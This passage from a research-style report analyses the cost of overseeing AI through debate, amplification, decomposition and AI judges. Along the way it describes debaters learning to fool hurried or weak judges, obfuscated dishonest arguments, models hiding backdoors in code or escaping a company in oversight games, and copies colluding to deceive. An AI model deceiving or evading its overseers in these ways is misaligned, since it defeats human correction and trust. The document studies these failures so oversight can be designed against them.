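The developers set limits on an agent before it started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. Reviewing was slow because they understood the agent's code less well than their own. After asking the agent to fix a fault, they felt they had to review everything again, since it might have changed something else.

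Most of them coped by using shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and lists of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

Some developers were stricter, and one read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system. But Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers generally aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

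Debate could improve this kind of review, because a critic that names one suspicious function shows a hurried reviewer where to look. But the same habits would make people poor judges in training. A debater rewarded for winning would learn to write convincing summaries if judges skim, and to sound authoritative if they defer on unfamiliar subjects, which is where a developer most needs debate. The software for the 2026 experiment on cognitive biases made participants wait a minimum time before moving on from each turn, and a developer using human judges would probably need something similar.

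The interviews are limited evidence. Twelve of the 17 developers, like the interviewers, worked at Microsoft, and most of them gave their agents small tasks that were easy to check. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, and output per developer had doubled by April 2026 in the firm that He and colleagues followed. Both changes would make the shortcuts more tempting.

### Replacing people with AI judges

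Using an AI model for every verdict would save far more than any improvement in how people judge. In the worked example, eight million AI verdicts cost about $4,000. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports costs of between about one cent and $4.11 per thousand checks of a response against a written criterion. A thousand human verdicts at 11 minutes each would cost about $2,900. That is at least 700 times the cost of the AI checks, though the checks are simpler than judging a debate.

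Using AI judges in place of people is the step with the least evidence behind it. In the story experiments by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 88% for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three.

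In that experiment, however, the stronger AI models were better judges than people. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both finished well above the 57.6% that people reached. The AI models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had less to learn from a debate and more correct answers that a debate could talk them out of. A developer who cared only about accuracy on those questions would choose GPT-5.2, with or without a debate. The case for human judges is stronger on questions whose answers no judge already knows. The evidence about AI judges on such questions comes mainly from the story experiments, where people did better.

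The training experiments are more encouraging, because the fixed AI judge used by Kenton and colleagues remained reliable for much longer with a critic than without one. But the problems were in mathematics, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of them by itself.

A developer who uses an AI judge can have people check a sample of its verdicts during training. About 400 human judgments are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often people and the AI judge agree. Twenty such checks over a run would take 8,000 judgments, or about 1,500 hours. They would cost about $23,500, less than 1% of the cost of having people judge a million debates.

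These checks reveal more when the human judges are more accurate. Suppose the AI judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% because the debaters have learned to fool it, and its mistakes are unrelated to those people make. If people are right 88% of the time, as in the story experiments, agreement between them and the AI judge falls by about 23 percentage points, which a sample of 400 would easily show. If people are right 57.6% of the time, agreement falls by less than five points. Detecting that drop equally clearly would take 25 times as many judgments and cost nearly $600,000.

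If the AI judge learned from human verdicts, it will make mistakes similar to people's. A debater that found an argument that fools both would keep winning, and comparing the AI judge's verdicts with human ones would not reveal the problem, however many were compared, because the two would still mostly agree.

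## Decomposition trees and how distillation avoids running them

Human time also limits amplification, because each subquestion may need subquestions of its own. The full tree of questions is far too large for people or models to work through.

### People consulting copies of themselves

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes the ideal that amplification approaches. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and thinks it is the best precise definition so far of a person's enlightened judgment.

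Readers of the post asked where the consulting stops. It stops if each Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the others into smaller ones. A Hugh trying to prove a conjecture might ask for three lemmas that would make the proof easy, and the copy working on one of those lemmas might ask for three simpler ones. If every Hugh passed his question on unchanged, the chain would never end and nobody would do any work.

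Suppose everyone splits a question into five, and this continues for ten levels. The number of questions in the tree is

1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ = (5¹¹ − 1)/4 = 12,207,031.

At ten minutes per question, people would need about two million hours to work through the tree and answer the one question at the top, or a year's work for a thousand people. At 7.6 cents an answer, the price in the earlier worked example, a language model would do it for about $930,000.

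One reader asked what a tree with ten levels could achieve if each person had a day to think and could ask ten subquestions. Such a tree contains 1.1 billion days of thought, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that it could start with people who knew no calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, at least if they could pass on references to material as well as plain messages, but he said most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus.

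A debate about the five-way tree would follow one branch. Alice states five subclaims, Bob disputes one, and Alice splits that one into five more. After ten levels she has stated 50 subclaims, and the judge checks only the last disputed one. At the worked example's lengths and prices, the 20 speeches would cost about $1.50. Ten more levels would add another 50 subclaims to the debate but make the tree nearly ten million times larger.

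The debate is much cheaper because nobody examines the 40 subclaims that Bob lets pass. This is safe only if he always disputes a false subclaim when there is one. If he could find it only by searching the tree, he would incur the $930,000 cost himself, so the saving depends on what the debaters have already learned in training.

### Paying for one level at a time

Amplification splits each training question only once and relies on what the model has already learned to answer the subquestions, so the work required grows with the number of levels in the decomposition tree, not with the tree's size.

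If each round uses *M* training questions, each question has *b* subquestions, and every round adds one level, then *d* rounds take about

*dM*(*b* + 1) model calls.

With five subquestions, ten rounds and 10,000 questions per round, distillation takes 600,000 calls, about a twentieth of what a single full tree takes. Running the tree for all 10,000 questions would take 122 billion. Even with a million questions per round, distillation would take 60 million calls, only about as many as five trees. After training, a new question takes one call. These figures leave out the compute used to update the model and assume that one round is enough to learn one level, which may be optimistic.

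Distillation can also remove duplicated work. A reader of Christiano's post noted that people in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. A model that has learned the lemma can use it in every branch.

The finished model does not keep the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues point out that it may solve a task completely differently from the person who split it, using shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this flexibility important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient. However, nobody can check the finished model's reasoning by reading through the steps of a tree.

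### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. One used a shuffling rule that sends each of 64 items to a new position, and the model had to say where an item would be after up to 63 applications of the rule. The decomposition splits a question about 32 applications into one about the first 16 and another about the next 16, starting from where the first 16 lead. Fully expanded, this becomes 32 look-ups, so running the tree is no faster than applying the rule repeatedly, and the model had to learn to skip most of the work.

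The other puzzles involved evaluating chains of definitions, finding the label attached to a group of connected points, finding the shortest path through a network, and adding up the values that matched a pattern.

Models that learned directly from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Models trained with amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to decompose a question, depending on the puzzle. If each example took a person one minute, 24,000 decompositions would take 400 hours, while ten million correct answers would take about 167,000 hours.

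In exchange, amplification used modestly more training steps and about twice as much compute per question. The extra compute went into producing the training answers. Each answer took 3 to 10 calls to the model and to the second model that imitated the decomposer. The main model then trained on each answer about ten times, which cost roughly as much as producing it. If the model trained on each answer *E* times, the compute relative to learning from ready-made answers would be about

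1 + 10/*E*.

That gives 2 for *E* = 10, but 11 for a developer who used each answer only once. RLAIF also has to generate answers, so amplification's overhead would be smaller against that baseline. The doubling did not slow training in 2018 because a separate machine produced the answers in parallel.

Reusing work on the background material saved much more. Most of the effort in answering a question about a hundred-page design document goes into understanding the document. Christiano and colleagues had the model process the background once and reused the result for many questions and their subquestions. This made training about ten times faster. A developer whose questions shared little background would lose most of that gain.

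The main limitation is that a hand-written program replaced the person. The program always split the puzzle correctly, and it received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where one application of the rule sends an item. The experiments showed that a model can learn stably from its own improving answers, but they did not test whether people can split real tasks well. Christiano and colleagues also expect realistic tasks to require many more examples, because imitating a person's decompositions could take a high-quality language model. The training questions would have to cover every kind of subquestion that might come up.

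### Whole books, and work that does not split

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to real text. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People wrote or compared summaries for individual steps, reading only the text the model had seen for that step.

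Decomposing the task saved a great deal of human time. Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and more than another hour to write the summary, over 50 times as long as one decomposed task. In the time needed for 100,000 labels on decomposed tasks, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books. A model trained only on the lowest two levels of the tree at the start of each book did about as well on full books as one trained on the whole tree. The best model's summaries were much worse on average than summaries by people, and just over 5% of the model's summaries received six points out of seven.

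Wu and colleagues did not distil the process into a single model, partly because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Newer models do not have that limit, but the other reason still applies. Most of the compute went into the passages at the bottom of the tree, and a distilled model would still have to read the whole book. If ten passages feed each summary, about 90% of the steps are at the bottom. Distillation can therefore save a lot of compute when the tree consists mostly of reasoning that a model can learn to skip, but little when it consists mostly of reading.

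The book project also shows that splitting a text can lose information. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A chapter summary may also omit a detail in a mystery novel that seems trivial until the last chapter, or dozens of small moments that together show resentment building but are each too minor to include.

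A similar failure in a safety task would be more serious. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. Once the question was split, the subtasks brought out what a conversation was about instead of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

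Christiano and colleagues reply that decomposition only has to help a little. The copies don't need to work in parallel, so a later subquestion can depend on an earlier answer. They also have no office politics or competing interests, and human organisations often do much better than individuals despite having both. The reply applies to some of the failures with books. The program's cuts were fixed in advance, and a person who could ask a follow-up question might easily have discovered that the man wanted a dance. The reply applies less well to scattered clues or deception, because the person would have to suspect the answer before asking the right question. In those cases a developer could spend compute on many subquestions and still train the model on a wrong answer.

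### Errors that build up

Even a task that splits well can go wrong as the tree gets deeper. If each answer requires five correct subanswers, and the subanswers at the bottom are right 99% of the time, the answers one level up are right about 95% of the time. The next level up is right about 78% of the time, and the one above that about 28%.

The loss was much smaller in the 2018 experiments. On the shuffling puzzle, answers assembled at one depth were only slightly less accurate than the model's own answers at the depth below. Some of the decompositions also included checks, which reduce errors but require extra subquestions. For shortest paths, the program tested whether a suggested next step was adjacent, and returned a question mark if the answers were inconsistent.

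Summaries of whole books were rated lower than those from any individual step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating at each level. People also agreed less about which summary was better when the text being summarized was less coherent, so the training signal was noisier higher up the tree. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why.

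Voting can stop random errors from building up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and language models working alone had always gone wrong within a few hundred moves. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of the model, which received the strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move, they sampled answers until one had *k* more votes than any other.

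If each call is right with probability *p*, and the developer wants all *s* steps to be right with probability *t*, then the required margin is

*k* = ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), rounded up,

and with a cost of *c* per call, the whole task costs about

*csk*/(2*p* − 1).

If the model is right 99.9% of the time, a 95% chance of completing the million-step task without an error requires a margin *k* of 3 and about three calls per move. A billion steps would require a margin of 4. The model's accuracy has a larger effect. At 90%, the million-step task requires a margin of 8 and about ten calls per move.

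Each vote has to cover only a small step. When one call produces *m* moves, the cost formula gains a factor of *p*^(*m* − 1) in the denominator, because two long sequences rarely match exactly. For the 99.9% model, asking for 10,000 moves at a time would make the task about 15,000 times more expensive.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, with a voting margin of 3, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake. They discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from muddled reasoning and made several wrong votes on the same move more likely. Nearly all the calls went into the first three rounds of voting, though one move needed 18 rounds.

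The same formula applies to the earlier five-way tree of 12.2 million questions. If a model answered each question correctly 99% of the time when given correct subanswers, a 95% chance of no errors would require a voting margin of 5. That would take about 62 million calls and cost $4.7 million at 7.6 cents per call. Voting at every step of a full tree is far more expensive than voting on a few training answers per round, so distillation remains attractive even when voting works.

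The Hanoi result is strong evidence that random errors need not limit the depth of a tree. But the model was given the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether it could follow a plan. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues also had agents propose and vote on ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results. They say the central open question is whether some important tasks have no such decomposition, or none that anyone can feasibly find.

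Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one. If every copy shares a blind spot or an intention to deceive, the wrong answer wins and extra votes make it look more certain. Meyerson and colleagues argue that narrow steps give agents less opportunity to collude. This is plausible for a call that is given only a few disks, but less so for one that decides how to divide up a research project.

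### Can distillation be safe and still competitive?

Distillation trains the model on a limited set of questions, and the model might behave badly on others. In a comment on Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), a reader called Ofer argued that making distillation trustworthy would make amplification uncompetitive. The developer would have to restrict the kinds of model it trained or how it searched for them. A rival without these restrictions could choose from more options and would probably end up with a stronger system.

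Ofer imagined OpenAI spending $10 million a year to build artificial general intelligence as fast as it could, and roughly estimated how much longer it would take to build an aligned version by amplification. He gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times and 60% for at most a hundred times. The doubling of compute in the 2018 experiments is small by comparison.

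Wei Dai, another participant in the thread, similarly thought that someone who optimises only for efficiency will probably get more of it than someone who also optimises for safety. Christiano was more hopeful. In 2017 he had put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign versions of the best reinforcement learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". In the thread he also gave about a 50% chance that things would be fine without coordination between developers, but Wei Dai asked what that figure covered.

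Ofer's estimates are guesses, and they cover only a narrow version of amplification in which distillation consists of supervised learning plus whatever makes it safe. Wei Dai's argument is hard to dispute, since a restriction can't improve the best available result, but it doesn't show how large the loss is. It also assumes that the rival can measure what it is optimising for. On tasks without known answers, a developer with fewer restrictions may be training against a flawed judge, as in the RLAIF run by Kenton and colleagues, where accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Neither side had measured what it takes to make distillation trustworthy, and the decomposition experiments don't measure it either. Debate has the same problem, because a debate-trained model could also behave differently on questions outside its training.

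### What it costs to keep the tree

A developer who distrusts distillation could keep the decomposition and run it for every question, so that people can inspect each step. The research organisation Ought took this approach for Elicit, its AI research assistant. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer can run a decomposed program on test questions, find the step that failed, improve or split it, and try again.

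One task was to say whether a clinical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The original program picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. The improved one asked about every paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98% on whether there was a placebo, and from 25% to 65% on what it was. Putting as much of the paper as possible into one prompt gave 69% and 30%, respectively. Accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%. The samples in these comparisons were small, between 20 and 100 questions.

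The gains require extra compute for every paper, and questioning each paragraph takes more compute as papers get longer. Some of that compute was unnecessary, since a simple keyword search scored 94% on identifying whether there was a placebo, though only 10% on describing it. Reppert and colleagues list distillation among the steps still needed to make complex decompositions competitive on cost.

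Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, work out when a decomposed system costs less than a single call. Let α be the number of tokens the system writes, divided by the number a single call to a strong model would write. Let *f* be the share that a cheaper model writes, and *r* the cheaper model's price as a fraction of the strong one's. Ignoring the cost of reading, the decomposed system is cheaper when

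α[(1 − *f*) + *fr*] < 1.

If the system writes three times as many tokens and the cheap model costs a fifth as much per token, the cheap model has to write at least 83% of them for the system to break even. Amplification's tree consists of copies of one model, so *r* is 1 and splitting the work saves money only if it reduces the total number of tokens written (α < 1).

Zettl and Gosmar compared a single model call with a system of three agents, a planner, a coder and a reviewer, on 135 short programming tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5 in all three roles, the system cost 3.22 times as much as the single call, took 3.24 times as long and solved no more tasks. Using the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 for planning and reviewing reduced the cost to about 1.26 times that of the single call, but the system solved fewer tasks. Each task was a single function or class, which leaves little for a second agent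 to add.

The overhead of using several agents varies widely between models. In tests of agents that answer questions from company data, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that using several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 for models that investigated thoroughly on their own and by 4.0 for models that tended to answer too early. With a single agent, the thorough models cost $1.97 per task and the hasty ones $0.18, so using several agents added more dollars per task for the thorough models despite their smaller multiplier.

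Decomposition looks better on long tasks, where a single agent has to keep track of more and more text. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan (2026) models a trade-off between the errors caused by a long context and the information lost when agents hand work to each other. Anchan measured both on a ledger-reconciliation task. The resulting model puts the break-even point at a depth of 10 and predicts that decomposition will be more reliable at 20, 50 and 100. A developer would still have to check whether the extra accuracy was worth the extra tokens.

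*SwarmBench* (2026) checked this by giving a single agent the same budget as a team. On four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, the single agent used the extra money to reflect and revise, and usually improved its original score. The results suggest that some of the team's advantage came from how it organised the work as well as from its larger budget, but four tasks and one small model are a narrow basis for a general rule.

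The agents in *Recursive Agent Optimization* learned to delegate to copies of themselves and built trees up to ten levels deep. They solved crafting puzzles harder than any they had trained on, and document tasks with more text than the model could take in at once. When subtasks could run in parallel, they finished up to 2.5 times faster than a single agent. Each crafting subtask had an automatic check, but the document tasks had none, so another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each subagent had succeeded. Training a tree this way requires a judge at every node that lacks an automatic check, and a weak judge's mistakes can affect the training at every level.

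## Whether the tax grows as tasks get harder

Nearly all experiments so far have measured oversight at one level of difficulty, usually on problems that a model can finish in minutes. A developer planning to supervise much more capable systems needs to know how the tax changes as tasks get harder.

### When a rising cost means a rising tax

Let *C* be the cost of having a model do a task and *O* the cost of overseeing that work. The tax at that level of difficulty is *O*/*C*. Harder tasks usually take more compute, so *C* can also stand for difficulty. Suppose three schemes oversee tasks costing $1, $100 and $10,000:

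| How oversight cost grows | $1 task | $100 task | $10,000 task | Tax on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More slowly than the task (*O* = √*C*) | $1 | $10 | $100 | 100%, 10%, 1% |
| In step with the task (*O* = 0.5*C*) | $0.50 | $50 | $5,000 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Faster than the task (*O* = 0.1*C*^1.5) | $0.10 | $100 | $100,000 | 10%, 100%, 1,000% |

Harder tasks cost more to oversee under all three schemes, but the tax rises only when the cost of oversight grows faster than the cost of the task. If overseeing a task that costs *C* costs *O* = *aC*^*b*, the tax is *O*/*C* = *aC*^(*b* − 1), which rises with *C* only when *b* is greater than 1. Evidence that harder tasks need longer debates is therefore not enough to show that the tax rises, because the tasks themselves cost more too.

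Tests on easy tasks can also be misleading, because the scheme whose cost grows fastest is the cheapest of the three on the $1 task. To estimate *b*, researchers would have to run one protocol at several difficulty levels and report the cost at each. None of the training experiments described so far did this.

In the earlier worked example, an answer with a critique cost about 1.8 times as much as the answer alone, mainly because the critic reasoned privately for as long as the solver. If critics always need about as much reasoning as solvers, *b* is 1 and the tax stays near 80% at every level of difficulty. The tax would rise only if finding a flaw became harder relative to producing the answer, or if the judge needed more help as the gap between its ability and the model's grew.

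### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges, and described the results in their 2020 progress report *Debate update*. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one with a few false steps among a great many true ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the false steps are.

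Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far beyond ordinary computers. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong without being able to say which, so the two positions look almost alike to the judge.

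Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof about a primality test. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

An obfuscated argument is easy to build. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that almost any conclusion follows from them. The debater never needs to know which assumptions are false.

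Refuting the argument can cost far more. Suppose the earlier tree, in which each question splits five ways for ten levels, has one false claim among the 9.8 million at the bottom. A critic who chooses branches at random will reach it, on average, once in 9.8 million debates. At about $1.50 a debate, the expected cost of finding it is $14.6 million, about 16 times the $930,000 needed to work through the whole tree once. Each extra level multiplies both figures by five. Barnes and Christiano make the same point about compute. A developer with enough compute to check that many steps could skip the debate, have both sides write out their full arguments, and run a checker over them.

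Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may help people verify arguments too large to understand unaided, but that those arguments may still have to be small relative to the compute used in training. The tax would then rise if explicit arguments grew faster than the work they justify. They think human experts already have this problem. An expert may reasonably be 90% confident because of long experience, yet be unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

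The problem mostly disappears when an argument is robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are false. If at least a tenth of the steps must be false for the argument to fail, 22 random checks of a failed argument will find a false step about 90% of the time, however long the argument is. The honest arguments about physics were not robust in this way. In one example, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of the individual claims for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

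These experiments involved a small group of people and a few physics questions, so they show that obfuscation is possible but not how common it would be. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate paper, has said that follow-up oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect obfuscation. If he is right, the lack of reports of it is only weak evidence that it is rare.

### A wider gap between the judge and the model

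When the critic is a copy of the model it criticises, it improves as that model does. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but, on most tasks, were also better at criticising their own answers. The critics roughly kept up with the solvers, which fits a steady tax better than a rising one.

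The judge may not keep up, especially if the judge is a person. Weaker judges needed an extra turn in the DeepMind training experiment, and debate helped in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap widens. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the overseer has a rating of *G* and the model it oversees has a rating of *H*, the overseer wins with probability

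*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for how well it played each side of four games. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and eventually levels off. The slopes show which side gains more from general ability. The last column gives the overseer's estimated chance of success when the model it oversees is rated 400 points higher in general ability.

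| Game | What the overseen model does | Side that gains more from general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides its identity from five players who discuss and vote | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that passes its tests | Overseen model | 10.0% |
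| Wargames | Tries to escape from an AI company in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The rates for the other three games are much lower, but an overseer acting at random would almost never win those games. All four figures are extrapolations to a 400-point gap, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377.

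If a judge's errors were independent, reaching 90% accuracy by majority vote would take about five verdicts from a judge who is right 75% of the time, about 40 from one who is right 60% of the time, and about 1,400 from one who is right 51.7% of the time. The number grows with the inverse square of the judge's advantage over guessing, so a small loss of accuracy near 50% adds many verdicts. Real judges tend to make the same mistake each time they see the same argument, and in that case no number of verdicts would be enough.

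A developer could instead close the gap in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides, that an overseer has an advantage of *A* points over a model of equal general ability, and that *n* equal stages cover a total gap of *D* points. The formula that Engels and colleagues derive then becomes

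success = (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))^(−*n*).

With an advantage of 400 points:

| Gap in general ability | Success with one stage | Best number of stages | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 2 | 58% |
| 800 | 9% | 4 | 33% |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 8 | 11% |

In this example, each doubling of the gap doubles the best number of stages and squares the chance of success. The pattern was less regular in the games that Engels and colleagues fitted. The best number of stages rose with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but in Backdoor Code two stages were best over a middle range of gaps and one was best at larger gaps.

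Engels and colleagues didn't measure cost, but each stage needs another trusted model and another round of oversight. If every stage cost the same, the total would rise in proportion to the gap. But the early stages use weaker models, which should be cheaper. If each model costs three times as much as the one below it, all the lower models together cost less than half as much as the top one, no matter how many there are. Adding stages therefore need not raise the tax. The falling chance of success is the more serious problem, because the table already uses the best number of stages and adding more would lower that chance further.

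### Doubly-efficient debate

Theorists have tried to design protocols that limit how much compute honesty requires. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks that someone can write out as *T* steps, each of which a person could judge. One debater writes out the steps and the other challenges one, as in the cross-examination described earlier. The honest debater can win with roughly *T* log *T* steps of compute, even against an opponent with unlimited compute, and the number of human judgments does not grow with *T*.

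Ignoring constant factors, the tax is then about log₂ *T*, which is 20 for a million steps and 40 for a trillion. The trillion-step task is a million times larger, but its tax is only twice as high. If the debater already has a solution and a written justification, the compute grows in proportion to *T* and the tax does not rise.

The bound is worse when human judgments vary, as they do in practice. It then depends on a number *K*, defined so that if every judgment shifts by one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by at most *K* points. The honest debater's compute grows as *K*²*T* log *T*, where *T* is the task's length. This is manageable if *K* stays constant, but when a conclusion depends on every step, *K* can be as large as *T*, and the compute then grows faster than *T*³.

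The number of human judgments can be large even when it is fixed. With *K* = 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. That number comes from constants in the proof, which a more careful analysis would probably reduce.

The larger difficulty is that *T* counts the steps in the version that people can check, while a trained model may use shortcuts to reach the answer in far fewer steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a human-checkable version can easily be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Suppose a model needs a million steps and the human-checkable version needs the square of that, a trillion. If every step takes the same compute, the tax is a million to one, and it rises in proportion to the model's own work. Doubly-efficient debate therefore gives a nearly flat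 tax only for tasks where the checkable version isn't much longer than the model's own.

If the debaters expanded only the disputed part of the long version, they would avoid most of this overhead, but obfuscated arguments would become a problem again because the critic has to know which part to dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the critic an easier job. The prover argues for an answer, and the critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely the prover's claims are to be true.

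1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction, and loses if she got the direction wrong.
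4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the two of them repeat the process on it for larger rewards.
5. A person judges the last claim, and the rules compare Bob's probability with that verdict.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can report his uncertainty accurately by giving each subclaim an 80% chance of being true, without having to find the flaw. Alice can gain only by finding a subclaim where his estimate is badly wrong, and she can't.

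Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold his own with a limited amount of compute, measured in calls to Alice's strategy. For *q* subclaims per level, *d* levels, a question of length *n* and a margin of error η, the limit is proportional to

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η².

For a fixed margin, the computation grows with the square of the depth, whereas the tree grows exponentially with depth. The number of subclaims, *q*, has to stay small, though, because the computation includes a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is 163,840 for five subclaims and 10.7 billion for ten.

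The protocol also needs the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. A training run needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates before the verdicts carry a useful signal. If five subclaims support each claim and the tree has ten levels, ρ and the number of debates are:

| How the five subclaims support the claim | ρ | Debates before a useful signal |
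|---|---|---|
| All five have to be true | 5 | about 9.8 million |
| A majority is enough, and three are true | 3 | about 59,000 |
| A majority is enough, and four are true | 2 | about 1,000 |
| A majority is enough, and all five are true | 1.67 | about 165 |

When every subclaim must be true, the protocol needs as many debates as there are claims at the bottom of the tree, so it saves nothing. Redundant evidence reduces the number of debates by a factor of thousands.

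The compute bound leads to a stricter condition. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), and the margin η must be smaller than that for the reward to be meaningful. Each extra level therefore multiplies Bob's limit by about ρ², while the tree grows by a factor of *q*. Under this bound, oversight grows more slowly than the tree only if ρ² is less than *q*. With five subclaims, ρ = 2 meets this condition but ρ = 3 does not. These are upper limits, so real debates could need much less compute, but the proof guarantees a falling tax only for quite redundant arguments.

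When stability fails, the protocol rejects even a true argument because it can't distinguish it from a false one built the same way. Buhl and colleagues describe the result as no answer, which is safe, but add that the protocol is not very useful if stability fails for a large fraction of relevant questions. In Leike's terms, the performance tax on those questions is infinite, since the developer can't get a supervised answer with any amount of resources. A developer who trained the model another way would still get answers to those questions, but not supervised ones.

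Some important kinds of work are inherently unstable. For example, one bad step invalidates a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Contracts and security-critical software may be harder to handle, because a single clause or line can matter as much as a step in a proof, but a formal check may not be available.

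*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how much of the saving comes from stability. It replaces the two debaters with one AI that answers a verifier's questions. If the final result stays the same whenever fewer than 1% of the human judgments behind it are wrong, the verifier needs on the order of 100 judgments, however many the task involves. For unstable computations, the verifier may have to check every judgment. A developer with stable tasks might therefore not need to pay for a second debater.

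Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more stable by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This multiplies the number of judgments by a constant, so it wouldn't make the tax rise with difficulty. It reduces random mistakes but wouldn't protect a long chain of steps that must all be correct, because a dishonest AI needs to get only one false step past the checks.

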